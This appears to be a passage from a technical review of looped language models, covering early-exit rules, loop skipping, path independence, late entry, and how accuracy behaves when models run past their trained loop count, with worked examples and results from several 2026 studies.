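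Disagreement between early and late answers is equally ambiguous. On 128 MMLU questions, Huginn's answers at loops 4 and 32 differed on 61. The later loops corrected 24 answers, made 7 correct answers wrong, and replaced 30 wrong answers with different wrong ones. Stopping at loop 4 would have changed almost half the answers but reduced the number of correct answers by only 17, or 13 percentage points. Both figures belong in a report, since they measure stability and performance respectively.

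### How scores can move while the answer stays fixed

A looped model can give the same answer after an early loop and after the last one, even if its scores for the candidate answers change substantially in between.

| Candidate | Early score | Change | Final score | Early gap behind A | Final gap behind A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +2 | 7 | | |
| B | 4 | +1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | +4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

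A wins both times, although every score changes by at least as much as A's early lead of 1. Suppose we know only that no score moved by more than 4. One candidate could have gained 4 while another lost 4, which would change the gap between them by 8, so we can't rule out a new winner. Luo and Yu identify three reasons why this calculation is too cautious:

- **Shared movement.** All three scores rose by at least 1, and a rise shared by every candidate cannot change the order. The changes range from 1 to 4, so no gap can have changed by more than 3.
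- **Direction.** Only gains on A threaten its lead. The change of 3 was between B and C, and the most that any rival gained on A was C's 2.
- **Pairing.** C gained 2 but started 3 behind. B started only 1 behind but lost further ground. Neither caught up.

Subtracting the largest possible change from the early lead gives a lower bound on A's final lead. In this example, the bound rises from 1 − 8 = −7 to 1 − 3 = −2 and then to 1 − 2 = −1. Pairing each gain with the right gap gives the actual final lead of 1.

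Luo and Yu measured how much each reason matters. They used 32 questions from each of two benchmarks and scored the full text of each answer. For every question, they found the earliest loop at which each version of the calculation guaranteed the final winner. On top of the effect of removing shared movement, accounting for direction and pairing moved that loop earlier by 22% to 34% of the full run. This is about seven to ten of Huginn's 32 loops, though they checked only three of the loops before the last.

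This calculation needs the final scores, so it can explain a finished run but can't serve as an exit rule. It does show why rules based on change can wait too long, because most of the change may be irrelevant to the answer. They can also stop too soon, because a very small change can reverse two candidates that are almost tied.

Later score changes do not necessarily favour the answer that leads at an early exit. Luo and Yu reassigned each set of score changes to the candidates in every possible order and counted how often the early leader would have stayed ahead. On MMLU, it stayed ahead 78% of the time with Huginn's real changes and 82% with the reassigned ones. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 70% and 77%. Ouro showed no clear difference between real and reassigned changes.

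### What a gate's exit time means

A gate's exit time could reflect how difficult the input is, how confident the model is or how the developers trained the gate. Popescu and colleagues' arithmetic models provide some evidence for difficulty, since their learned gates gave more probability to later loops on expressions with more operations. Ordinary measures of confidence followed difficulty too. In the models with fixed, equal weights, entropy averaged over each group of questions rose with each increase in the number of operations.

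*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares the gate of Ouro-2.6B with the model's internal states. A Jacobian lens translates the state inside a loop into words, using a linear map calculated from the model's average response to small changes in its state. On a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top word at the end of loop 1. On a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, "Italy" became readable in loop 2. The answer to 47 + 38 did not settle inside the loop until loop 4.

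On ordinary text, the exit gate assigned average exit probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 to the four loops. The model's top word after loop 3 matched its final one for 92% of tokens. Wang and Reid take the gate's probabilities as independent support for their account that the model finishes most of its work by loop 3.

The match between the gate's probabilities and the loops where answers settle is looser than that. On average, the gate gives almost half its probability to loop 4, although that loop changes the top word for only 8% of tokens. The averages also don't show that the gate stops late on the same tokens whose answers settle late. Wang and Reid infer from the average probability of 0.34 at loop 3 that the model would stop there for a third of tokens, but the average would be the same if every token had identical probabilities, with 0.34 at loop 3. The running totals after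 loops 1 to 4 would then be 0.03, 0.17, 0.51 and 1 for every token, and all tokens would stop at loop 2 with a threshold of 0.1, loop 3 with 0.5 and loop 4 with 0.6.

Mishra and colleagues found that across the Ouro models, nearly all tokens stopped at loop 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and almost none at loop 1. Most tokens stopped at the same loop as the token before them. They trace this to the entropy term in the training loss, which pushes every token's exit probabilities towards an even spread across loops, however easy the token is.

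They tested the explanation by training pairs of 160-million-parameter models on the same text. One model in each pair had the usual pressure on every token, and the other had it only on the batch average. The second kind stopped different tokens at very different loops, and in a few samples they inspected, commas and spaces stopped early. The training objective alone can therefore determine whether exit times vary with the input.

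Ouro's gate does not just follow a fixed pattern, though. In the Thinking models at the lowest threshold, only about 20% of generated tokens went beyond loop 2, yet the larger model scored almost ten points higher than it did when every token got two loops. Running a random 20% of tokens past loop 2 instead would show how much of this gain came from choosing the right tokens.

Even a gate that responds to the input may not measure difficulty. Zhu and colleagues' extra training stage teaches the gate to estimate whether another loop is worthwhile. It compares the prediction loss before and after a loop, and sets a target for continuing of

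w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005)),

where I is the improvement (zero if the loss rose) and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. No improvement gives 0.44, so the target never gets close to zero. Under this scheme, a token that the model keeps getting wrong looks the same as one that it already has right, because extra loops help neither. An early exit can therefore mean that the question was easy or that the model was stuck.

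The exit loop doesn't mark when the computation finishes. In *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) built a system that decides on each exit one loop in advance, so that it can prepare the next batch of tokens. They found that deciding earlier did not reduce accuracy, so the signal to stop was evidently available before the exit.

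For questions with single-token answers, the experimenter can shuffle the exit loops among the questions, keeping the number of exits at each loop the same, and use a saved sweep to score the answers again. If accuracy doesn't fall, the gate's exit times contain no useful information about which questions need more loops.

### Choosing the best exit with the answer key

Some analyses count a question as solved if any exit gives the right answer, and present the result as what the model could achieve with a perfect exit rule. This method uses the answer key to choose the exit, so it counts lucky guesses as successes. The first-correct loop can also reflect a lucky guess. With four exits and four answer options, guessing independently at each exit would score 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%. In a real model, the method can severely inflate the score when answers change often between exits.

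In Luo and Yu's counts for Huginn on ARC-Challenge, accuracy was 24% at loop 4 and 21% at loop 32, no better than guessing at either. Huginn answered 54 of the 128 questions (42%) correctly at one or both of these loops. Two independent guesses per question would give 44%. An analyst who picked the better exit for each question would report a large benefit from flexible loop counts in a model that showed no ability on the task.

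A usable exit rule has to work without knowing the correct answers. The experimenter should choose its threshold on separate questions, as Popescu and colleagues did, and then report the rule's accuracy and mean number of loops on the test set. The best-exit score is still an upper limit on what a rule could achieve with the model's answers, but much of the gap between a rule's accuracy and that limit may be due to luck that no rule could exploit.

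## Skipping loops and changing the starting state

An early exit removes loops only from the end of a run. An experimenter can also skip loops elsewhere, or start the run from a different state, while keeping the weights and the question the same. The experimenter still scores the model's answers, but some of these changes require more access to the model than an ordinary loop sweep does.

| Change | What the experimenter has to control |
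|---|---|
| Leave out loops when all loops apply the same map | The loop count |
| Leave out a particular loop when the loops differ | The code that runs the loops |
| Draw new starting noise | The random seed |
| Start from a chosen state, such as another question's final state | The state itself (write access) |
| Let a token enter at a late loop | The state and the cache |

Write access means that the experimenter can put chosen numbers into the state. They don't have to know what the numbers represent.

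### Why skipping a loop often changes nothing

For a given question, let G be the map that one loop applies to the state, and let sⱼ be the state after loop j. In a run of T loops, skipping k loops after loop j means applying the remaining T − j − k loops directly to sⱼ. Zhang and colleagues show that this can't affect the answer if sⱼ is a fixed point s*, where G(s*) = s*. Applying G to s* any number of times gives s*, so the full and shortened runs end in the same state and the readout gives the same answer. The proof doesn't depend on how the state reached s*, so an unchanged answer is no evidence about the loops before that point.

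In practice, states often come close to a fixed point without reaching it. If each late loop moves the state by at most ε, skipping k of them changes the final state by at most kε. In 64 small models that Zhang and colleagues trained, each loop in the final third of the run changed the state by less than 1% of its size on solved inputs. A shift that small will rarely change the answer unless two candidates are almost tied.

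The 64 models learned either to track parity or to add one to a binary number, and all of them were perfect at the lengths used in training. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 1, and even models that differed only in their random seed ranged from 0.10 to 0.95. Zhang and colleagues tested skipping on the 50 models that solved at least eight inputs of length 24. Every answer these models had solved stayed correct when one loop was skipped. The other 14 models solved too few inputs to test and were probably among the worst at generalising, so accuracy may have varied less among the tested models than among all 64. Even so, the skipping result was the same for all 50 models, so it can't explain any difference between them.

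### A worked example with convergence at loop 6

To address this, Zhang and colleagues skip one, two or four consecutive loops from every possible starting point and compare each gap with the loop at which the model finishes its work. They report that models which solve positions in order keep all their answers only if the gap starts after that loop.

This result is puzzling, because skipping loops that all apply the same map has the same effect as stopping early. Which loops are skipped can matter only if the loops differ, for example because the model receives a step number or a new piece of the input in each one.

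Suppose a model runs for 16 loops, its answer last changes at loop 6, and its state stays fixed after that. The table compares a plain loop with a model that uses step numbers to add item 1 of a six-item list in loop 1, item 2 in loop 2 and so on.

| Loops left out | Plain loop | Loop t adds item t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same answer (15 loops run) | Wrong total |
| 9 | Same answer (15 loops run) | Same answer |
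| 3 to 6 | Same answer (12 loops run) | Wrong total |
| 9 to 12 | Same answer (12 loops run) | Same answer |
| 3 to 13 | Different answer (5 loops run) | Wrong total |

In the plain loop, skipping loop 3 is harmless even though the model had not finished by then, because the remaining loops make up for it. The answer changes only when the gap is longer than ten loops. An ordinary sweep already shows that five loops are too few.

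In the step-numbered model, skipping any one of the first six loops makes the total wrong. An average over all 16 positions would hide this pattern, because 62.5% of single-loop skips would still leave the answer correct, so the results should be plotted by position. The experimenter also has to keep the original step numbers after the skipped loop. If loop 3 is skipped and the code renumbers the rest, the next loop adds item 3 as usual and the run is just one loop shorter.

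### Path independence

Changing the starting state can show whether the result depends on where the run began, which changing the loop count can't. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a computation path independent if it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. That behaviour can be a fixed point or a repeating cycle. For example, the rule x → (x + 1)/2 is path independent. Starting from 0 it gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, starting from 9 it gives 5, 3 and 2, and both sequences approach 1. The rule x → x + 1 is not path independent, because its value always depends on the start.

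Anil and colleagues studied equilibrium models, which are looped networks that take their output from the state where the loop settles. They measure path independence with an "asymptotic alignment" score:

1. Run two questions from the usual starting state and save both final states.
2. Run each question again, starting from the other question's final state.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each question's two final states, and average the results.

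A score of 1 means the final states point in the same direction. The score is computed from hidden states, so it isn't a purely behavioural measure. To use only outputs, an experimenter can start the run for each question from a state that holds the answer to another question, then check whether the model still answers the question it was given.

One network with a score of 0.32 solved 87% of 13 × 13 mazes from its usual starting state. When Anil and colleagues searched for starting states that would make it fail, it solved none. A network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze in both conditions. Across many networks, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate on a mixture of familiar and harder problems, provided that they ran for enough loops.

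Anil and colleagues tested whether path independence causes this advantage by retraining 12 networks that compute running sums modulo two. Starting half the training examples from noise raised both the score and accuracy, and so did varying the number of loops. Penalising agreement between runs from different starts lowered both. These results support a causal link, but the changes to training could also have affected accuracy in other ways. For instance, varying the loop count directly prepares a network for longer runs.

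The score was a much poorer guide in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They trained three groups of 16 models, varying only the random seed within each group, and compared measurements at training lengths with accuracy on inputs two and four times as long.

| Task | Correlation with path independence | Correlation with work finished at length 32 |
|---|---|---|
| S₄ (24 rearrangements) | +0.31 | +0.83 |
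| A₅ (60 rearrangements) | −0.66 | +0.90 |
| Parity | +0.21 | +0.58 |

The last column uses how far the model gets through a 32-element input within its scheduled loops. With 16 models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.5 in absolute value to be clearly different from zero. The only path-independence correlation that large is the negative one, where models with higher scores generalised worse. A likely reason is that many of the A₅ models never learned the task, and a failed model can settle into the same useless state from any starting state.

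The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Anil and colleagues compared networks with different designs and training settings, and included harder problems when they calculated the score. Zhang and colleagues compared random seeds and calculated the score only at lengths the models had trained on.

Path independence also doesn't distinguish step-by-step computation from a shortcut. In the earlier pointer example, one block correctly follows the pointers one step at a time and stops when its count of remaining steps reaches zero. If we start it from another question's final state, the count is already zero, so it keeps the wrong letter forever and fails the test. The block that looks up the answer from the re-injected question passes, because it gives the right letter from any starting state.

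### Random starting states in Huginn

Looped models commonly start from zeros or random noise, according to *Solve the Loop* (2026). Geiping and colleagues chose noise for Huginn partly because earlier work suggested it encourages path independence.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test on eight models by adding noise to the starting state at the last token of the prompt. They compared the answers with those from a run without added noise. In Huginn and two other models that re-read the prompt in every loop, the rates of refusals, broken text and fluent answers barely changed, even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state.

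Individual answers changed more than these rates suggest. At that noise level, the average word overlap with the original answers was between 0.39 and 0.77, depending on the model. Under the two strongest noise settings, 14 of Huginn's 90 original refusals were no longer refusals, and 15 of its 1,260 other answers became refusals, so its refusal rate stayed at 7%. Long answers are likely to differ somewhat in wording, so questions with single-token answers would give a cleaner test.

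The Ouro models gave intact answers until the noise was as large as the state. At four times that size, they produced broken text or wrote fluently about unrelated topics. This isn't a fair comparison with Huginn, because Ouro has no re-injection and the noise damages its only copy of the question. Anil and colleagues point out that a model without re-injection can't be path independent unless it ignores its input, because the input enters only through the starting state.

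The models that withstood the noise re-read the prompt and had also been trained from random starting states, so we can't tell from these results which of the two matters. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) varied only the starting state in 730-million-parameter models that re-read their input. Models that started from the embedded input did better on six of ten benchmarks, while those with random starts did better by 3.34 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.22 on GSM8K. Good accuracy therefore doesn't require random starts. The paper's comparison didn't run the same model from several starting states, so we can't conclude from it whether re-reading alone makes a model robust.

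A sweep on Huginn can run each question from several random starting states at every loop count and plot how often all the answers agree. If agreement rises with the loop count, the loops are probably removing the influence of the starting noise. The plot should also include accuracy and the share of the most common answer, since a model that always outputs "Yes" will give the same answer from any starting state.

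### Late entry

Late entry changes the starting state for one token at a time. The earlier tokens have already run all their loops and stored their vectors in the cache. The new token skips its early loops and runs only the last ones, where it can attend to those stored vectors.

Jin and colleagues first tried this on the released Ouro models without further training. They ran only loop 4 on the new token and measured how often the resulting prediction matched the one from the full four-loop run on GSM8K solutions.

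| What loop 4 receives | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| The token's raw embedding | 55.2% | 75.1% |
| The embedding after a fitted linear map | 81.6% | 91.9% |
| The true state after loop 3 | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| For comparison: every token runs loop 1 only | 93.8% | 94.9% |

Skipping the first three loops does a lot of damage at first, but much of it comes from a mismatch in format. The linear map uses only the current token, so it can't restore anything the skipped loops would have gathered from the rest of the text, yet it closes 60% to 70% of the gap between the raw embedding and the true state. The block can process a raw embedding, since it does so in every first loop, but it had not learned to use one to look things up among cache entries from loop 4.

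Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models in two short stages, with late entry included in the second. Agreement with one loop rose to 94.8% for the smaller model and 96.2% for the larger. They also trained a version of the larger model to exit early, using the same data and number of steps. Late entry scored 83.9% on GSM8K and early exit 66.9%, both with two loops per token and a decoder that proposes several tokens at once.

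The cache explains much of this advantage. In the earlier comparison of two-loop and four-loop caches, the GSM8K score was about ten points higher with the deeper cache. This gain comes from the cache even though the tokens also ran different loops in the two conditions, because Ouro's loops share their weights and the tokens started from raw embeddings both times. The loop number therefore determined only which cache entries the tokens read.

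Huginn shows the same effect. After training for late entry, it scored 39.6% on GSM8K with eight loops per new token, the same as with all 32. When every token stopped after eight loops, it scored 26.3%. A version trained for early exits also scored higher with late entry (32.7%) than with early exits (27.1%), although it had not been trained for late entry.

These results suggest that much of what a model needs to predict the next word is stored with the earlier tokens, in the vectors from their later loops. They don't show that the skipped loops are unnecessary, because in Jin and colleagues' decoder each new token still completes all its loops shortly afterwards for later tokens to use. Fine-tuning may also have changed where the model stores information, since adjusting the shared block for late entry changes every loop.

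Overall agreement can also be high even when a model fails on the few tokens that matter most. On 68% of the tokens, the full model gave its top choice a probability of at least 95%, and late entry with two loops agreed with it on essentially all of them. On the 6% where the top choice had a probability below 50%, agreement fell to 82.7%. With one loop per token, agreement was 96.2%, but accuracy on GSM8K was 62.9%, compared with 86.7% for four loops in the same decoder.

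The test also used written solutions, whose text already contains the intermediate results, so late entry might work much less well when the model has to answer immediately. To check this, an experimenter could give the model a pointer question, run all the loops on every token before the last, and use late entry only for the last token, which produces the answer. If the answer stayed correct as the number of pointer steps increased, most of the steps were probably computed at the earlier tokens. If it failed only on longer chains, the missing steps were more likely to be computed in the answer token's own early loops.

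## Running a model past its trained loop count

An experimenter can skip loops or change the starting state without exceeding the loop count used in training. Running more loops than that is a harder test, because the block then receives states that it may not have received in training. A good curve up to r₀ does little to predict performance beyond it.

### From larger mazes to overthinking

Bansal and colleagues noted that the early deep thinking networks from Schwarzschild and colleagues' *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* made only modest gains on larger puzzles. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 13 × 13 mazes, and networks that computed running sums could handle strings of up to 48 bits. With many more loops, their answers often became unusable.

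To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues added input recall and progressive training, their method of restarting from partly finished states. The training loss is

L = (1 − α) L_full + α L_progressive.

L_full is the loss after a full run of m loops, and L_progressive is the loss after a restarted run of at most m loops in total. For the running sums, α was 1, so the network learned only from the restarted runs.

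Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that without recall, the fixed points of a looped network can't depend strongly on the input. This is a theoretical reason to use recall, but later experiments show that recall doesn't guarantee a good curve.

### Four shapes beyond training

Past r₀, accuracy can rise, stay level, peak and decline, or collapse to around the floor. Each shape supports a different conclusion.

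| Shape | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | The extra loops do useful work on these questions | Whether they carry out more steps or improve the answers in some other way |
| Plateau | The extra loops do no net harm within the sweep | Whether the model holds a solution, repeats a constant answer or gains as much as it loses |
| Peak and decline | Loops after the peak damage more answers than they repair | Whether the damage hits finished answers or unfinished ones |
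| Collapse | The model no longer gives usable answers at these loop counts | What it can do with fewer loops |

The shape of the curve describes how a model behaves on a particular set of questions over a particular range of loop counts. A sweep that ends too soon can make a collapse look like a plateau or even a rise.

### A rise with longer chains of facts

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, provide some of the clearest evidence of a rise. They trained small looped transformers on an artificial set of facts about 200 entities. A question names a starting entity and a series of relations, as in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", and the model has to output the entity they lead to. The prompt doesn't contain the facts, so the model has to recall each one from its weights.

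Training started with single facts and two-hop questions. Kohli and colleagues added questions with the next number of hops only when the model got 95% of held-out questions right at the current number. They trained some models with a fixed number of loops, from one to eight, and others with a random number between two and eight.

At their trained loop counts, the models struggled with chains longer than those in training. Extra loops helped models trained with more than four loops handle these longer chains. A model trained with six loops on chains of up to 13 hops reached 17 hops, and one trained with eight loops on up to 16 hops reached 24.

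These two models differ in their training questions as well as their loop counts, so Kohli and colleagues trained another set of models, all on the same questions of at most 12 hops. The six-loop model reached 14 hops, while the eight-loop model and the random-count model both reached 19.

This is much stronger evidence than a rise on an ordinary benchmark. Every answer is a single entity, so better formatting can't explain why longer chains need more loops, and guessing at random among 200 entities would be right only 0.5% of the time. However, the curves don't show one hop per loop, since a model that handles 16 hops in eight loops averages two hops per loop. At that rate, 24 hops would take 12 loops.

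*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined the internal states of one type of looped transformer on a similar task. It found that the position the model attends to moves forward by one token per loop, and that this continues beyond the maximum training input length of 12. This supports the interpretation that the model works through the input sequentially.

Kohli and colleagues' model trained with random loop counts stopped improving on long chains beyond 15 loops. They also measured how far the correct entity's score exceeded that of the highest-scoring alternative. This lead grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank steadily, even on short chains, and the peak was lower for longer chains. Training with random loop counts slowed the decline, but feeding the input back in at every loop did not eliminate it.

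Extra loops don't help if the model hasn't learned a step it can repeat. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trained standard looped transformers on expressions nested one or two levels deep, and gave them the true depth of each test expression. On one of three tasks, accuracy fell from 100% at depth two to 10% at depth three. It fell to 55% and 37% on the other two. If accuracy doesn't rise as the loop count increases, that is therefore weak evidence that the sweep used too few loops.

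### A finite window of useful loops

For one simplified model, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, derive how many extra loops will help before they start to hurt. The model receives a graph and has to decide, for every pair of vertices, whether a path connects them. Its state is a table with one number for each pair. After t loops, the state is

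Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) × (P^(3ᵗ) − E).

P describes one step of spreading information from each vertex to its neighbours, E is the same for all pairs, and γ is a learned number. Each loop triples the number of spreading steps, so three loops give 27 steps and six give 729.

If γ were exactly 1, the block would only spread information. The spreading is usually incomplete after the trained number of loops, which leaves some error in the output. Mixing in a little of E reduces that error, so training settles on a γ slightly below 1. This does almost no harm at the trained loop count, but the exponent grows quickly as more loops are run.

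Yang and colleagues trained a block with three loops on eight separate paths of four vertices each. With six loops, the block correctly classified every pair of vertices on two separate paths of 16 vertices each, but it failed with too few or too many loops. The table below shows the values their formulas give for this example. The last column is the factor that multiplies the graph-dependent part of the state.

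| Loops | Spreading steps | Weight on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (trained) | 27 | 99.98% |
| 6 | 729 | 99.4% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 61% |
| 11 | 177,147 | 22% |

With a readout threshold of one half, the model starts to label unconnected pairs as connected when this weight drops below a third. The formulas therefore guarantee correct answers from six to ten loops. At 11 loops, the model would label every pair as connected. The bias that causes this removes only about 0.02% of the weight at the trained loop count, so no accuracy test would detect it there.

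The test questions determine whether the decline is visible. If every vertex in a test graph is connected to every other, "all connected" is the correct answer, and accuracy stays at 100% however many loops the model runs. An experimenter who tested only such graphs would see no decline, even if the model's state no longer contained the graph.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training with more loops widened the useful window. The theory assumes attention without the usual softmax, idealised training and a single task. It proves that a tiny learned bias can produce a finite window, but it doesn't explain why a large model such as Ouro gets worse after four loops.

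### Solved puzzles that come undone

In the connectivity example, too many loops erase the input, but the Tiny Recursive Model loses accuracy because it overwrites finished solutions. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the model on very hard Sudoku puzzles for 72 updates of 26 layers each. Accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates and fell to 58.1% after 72.

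The model lost many more solutions than the fall of four points suggests. Li and colleagues followed puzzles from the update at which the model first solved them. It began to lose solutions nine updates later, and after 36 updates it had lost 19.7% of them. Newly solved or regained puzzles probably made up for most of these losses. Soon after a puzzle was solved, the change in the state per update dropped to 3% of the state's size, but it then climbed back to 10%. Measurements that stopped at the low point would have suggested that the state was settling.

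Their remedy, InfiLoop, changes what each loop passes on. The ordinary model replaces its old state with the block's new output. InfiLoop moves only part of the way,

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + gₜ (zₜ − hₜ₋₁),

where zₜ is the new output and gₜ is a number between 0 and 1. A small learned scorer sets gₜ by comparing the new output's score with the accumulated scores of earlier ones. On puzzles that the model eventually solved, gₜ averaged about 0.40 during the search, jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the solution and then returned to 0.56.

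InfiLoop reached 90.9% at the depth where the ordinary model scored 58.1%, and every puzzle it solved was still solved 36 updates later. The step size of 0.56 would not preserve a solution by itself, because each update still applies more than half of the change the block computes. The block must therefore have learned to compute almost no change to a solved state.

The ordinary model's decline may depend on how the experimenter lengthens the run. Li and colleagues also report 83.65% for a retrained Tiny Recursive Model at 24,960 layers, far above the 62.2% peak, and they don't reconcile the two results in their main text. The model has nested loops, so two runs with the same number of layers can differ in which loop was extended. The lost solutions are good evidence of overthinking in the run they tracked, but the curve doesn't establish a general limit on the model.

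### When input length determines the loop count

Many experiments on longer inputs tie the loop count to the input length during training. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2025), the solutions for copying and parity use n loops for an input of length n, and the solution for addition uses n + 1. This gives each problem enough computation, but training never pairs a short input with many loops or a long input with few.

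The model can then learn a rule that works only for the pairs of length and loop count it saw in training. If all 10-digit additions in training ran for 11 loops, nothing in training would penalise a block that ruined the answer on loop 12. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) found that among training runs with similar accuracy on familiar lengths, some continued to work on longer ones, while others collapsed soon after leaving the training range. The paper attributes this variation to the link between length and loop count.

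Randomising the number of loops during training sharply reduced the variation and made predictions more stable across loop counts. Kuo and colleagues also tested a learned schedule on binary addition, copying and two other tasks. It often improved the balance between accuracy and stability, but it could stabilise a computation that didn't extend to longer inputs. A flatter curve after such training may therefore mean only that the model gives consistent results across loop counts, even if its method fails on longer inputs.

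An experimenter can test whether a model has learned the link between input length and loop count by holding the length fixed and varying the loop count, then doing the reverse.

### Harder questions of the same size

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group behind the circuit and pointer tasks, avoids part of this problem by using difficulty ladders, which are sets of questions that need more and more steps while the input stays the same size. It trains models on the lowest rungs and tests them on all rungs.

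- **Sudoku:** the board is always 9 × 9, and the share of empty cells rises from 20% to 70%. Training stops at 50%.
- **Reachability:** the model marks which of 16 nodes it can reach from a starting node. The furthest one is 2 to 12 steps away, and training uses 2 and 3.
- **Addition:** both numbers have 32 bits, and the longest run of carries grows from 2 to 28. Training uses 2 and 4.

Viakhirev and colleagues trained all models with 16 loops on 800 examples per rung, then ran them for up to 128 loops. Their own design, CoRE, re-injects the input and mixes information along the structure of the problem (the rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku). Its training loss includes a settling term, which penalises movement of the state in the last loop. The first two columns of figures below show mean accuracy on the first rung above training. The last column shows the largest fall, on any rung, from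 a model's best accuracy to its accuracy at 128 loops.

| Task and model | 16 loops | Best loop count | Largest fall by 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, CoRE | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Sudoku, CoRE without settling term | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Reachability, CoRE | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Reachability, CoRE without settling term | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Addition, Tiny Recursive Model variant | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
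| Addition, Universal Transformer variant | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The table contains a rise, a plateau and large declines. Some runs of the Universal Transformer variant fell from 0.95 at 32 loops to 0.05 at 128. A sweep that stopped at 32 would have recorded them as successes.

Viakhirev and colleagues picked the best loop count for each run on the same questions they report, which inflates the second column, but the Sudoku gain of 15 points over about 20 runs is too large for this to explain easily. Only about 6% of the boards on that rung have a single solution, and the scoring accepts any legal completion. CoRE matched the generator's own solution on only 6.2% of boards. The extra loops therefore mostly helped it find a legal completion of an ambiguous board, which is a somewhat different skill from deducing a unique solution. The task is still demanding, since several of the other designs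 scored zero under the same scoring rule.

These results also don't show that extra loops let a model carry out more sequential steps than it had loops in training. The longest reachability question takes 12 steps, fewer than the 16 training loops. To test that claim, Viakhirev and colleagues retrained models on addition with only eight loops. Mean accuracy over 25 runs was 0.06 on questions with 16 carries in a row and 0.02 on those with 28. One of the first five runs had done well on both, but this didn't replicate.

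### Four criteria for useful extra loops

Viakhirev and colleagues propose four criteria, and count a model as making good use of extra loops only if it meets them all:

1. **Accuracy rises.** On questions harder than any in training, accuracy improves past the trained loop count.
2. **Harder questions take longer.** The convergence time grows with difficulty, and the answer that the model settles on is correct.
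3. **The answer forms gradually.** The correct answer moves up the readout's ranking over several loops, instead of being at the top from the start.
4. **The answer lasts.** Further loops neither change it nor make it worse.

Each criterion excludes cases that the others allow. A model that outputs a guess immediately and never changes it meets the fourth criterion but not the third. A model that reaches the solution but stops producing it in later iterations can meet the first criterion and fail the fourth.

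CoRE meets all four criteria on Sudoku. Its convergence time grew from 2.8 loops on the easiest boards to 19.6 on the hardest, past the 16 loops used in training. On addition, the Tiny Recursive Model variant took about 15 loops to settle on questions with 16 carries. Viakhirev and colleagues stress that passing the criteria doesn't prove that a model has learned a particular algorithm. For example, a model that refines a partial answer in some general way could also pass.

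### Why a plateau is ambiguous

A level curve has at least five possible explanations. The one often assumed is that the model has finished and further loops leave its answer unchanged.

**The model may always give the same answer.** Viakhirev and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Huginn on a test of carrying digits. It scored 84% at every depth by giving the same answer to every question, and its state barely moved.

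**Gains and losses may cancel.** The Tiny Recursive Model lost almost a fifth of its solutions while its accuracy changed by a few points.

**The plateau may be temporary.** Kohli and colleagues found that exiting once the output barely changes often stopped the loop too early, because the model could still be uncertain. They got better results by also requiring low entropy. A decline can start late, as in the connectivity model, which stays perfect from loop 6 to loop 10 before declining.

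The questions may not need the extra loops. CoRE already has enough loops for reachability at r₀, so its plateau shows that longer runs don't hurt performance but can't show whether they help.

Viakhirev and colleagues' results also show that a plateau is weak evidence that the state has settled. They classed 164 runs that had learned their task as settling (17), marginal (129), meaning that small disturbances neither grow nor shrink much, or drifting (18). With extra loops, no settling run lost more than 0.4 points, but about 70% of the marginal runs and 78% of the drifting runs also lost no more than ten points. Only 17 (14%) of the roughly 121 runs without a large decline had settled.

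The share of the most common answer and a table of changed answers can rule out the first two cases. Finding out whether the answer will stay the same beyond the sweep requires measuring the state.

### When an answer can no longer change

Viakhirev and colleagues prove a simple condition under which further loops can't alter the answer. Let δₜ be the distance that the state moves between loop t and loop t + 1. The total movement still to come is

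Rₜ = δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + δₜ₊₂ + …

The decision margin μ is how far the state can move in any direction before the readout gives a different answer. If Rₜ is smaller than μ at loop t, the answer is final, because the state can't end up further away than the total distance it travels.

Suppose the state moves by 0.8 between loops 1 and 2, and each later movement is half the one before. The total movement still to come is then 1.6 after loop 1 and halves with each loop, reaching 0.2 after loop 4. If the margin at loop 4 is 0.3, the remaining movement is too small to change the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because this reasoning applies to right and wrong answers alike.

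If the state's remaining movement has no limit, no number of unchanged answers guarantees that the next one will be the same. For example, if every loop moves the state by 0.1 towards a boundary 5.05 away, the answer stays the same for 50 loops and changes on the 51st.

The state may not settle even if its movements shrink towards zero. If it moves in one direction by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, it will eventually cross any boundary in its path. A boundary at distance 5 takes 83 loops to cross, and the last of those loops moves the state by only about 0.012. A rule that stops when the state hardly moves would have stopped long before the crossing.

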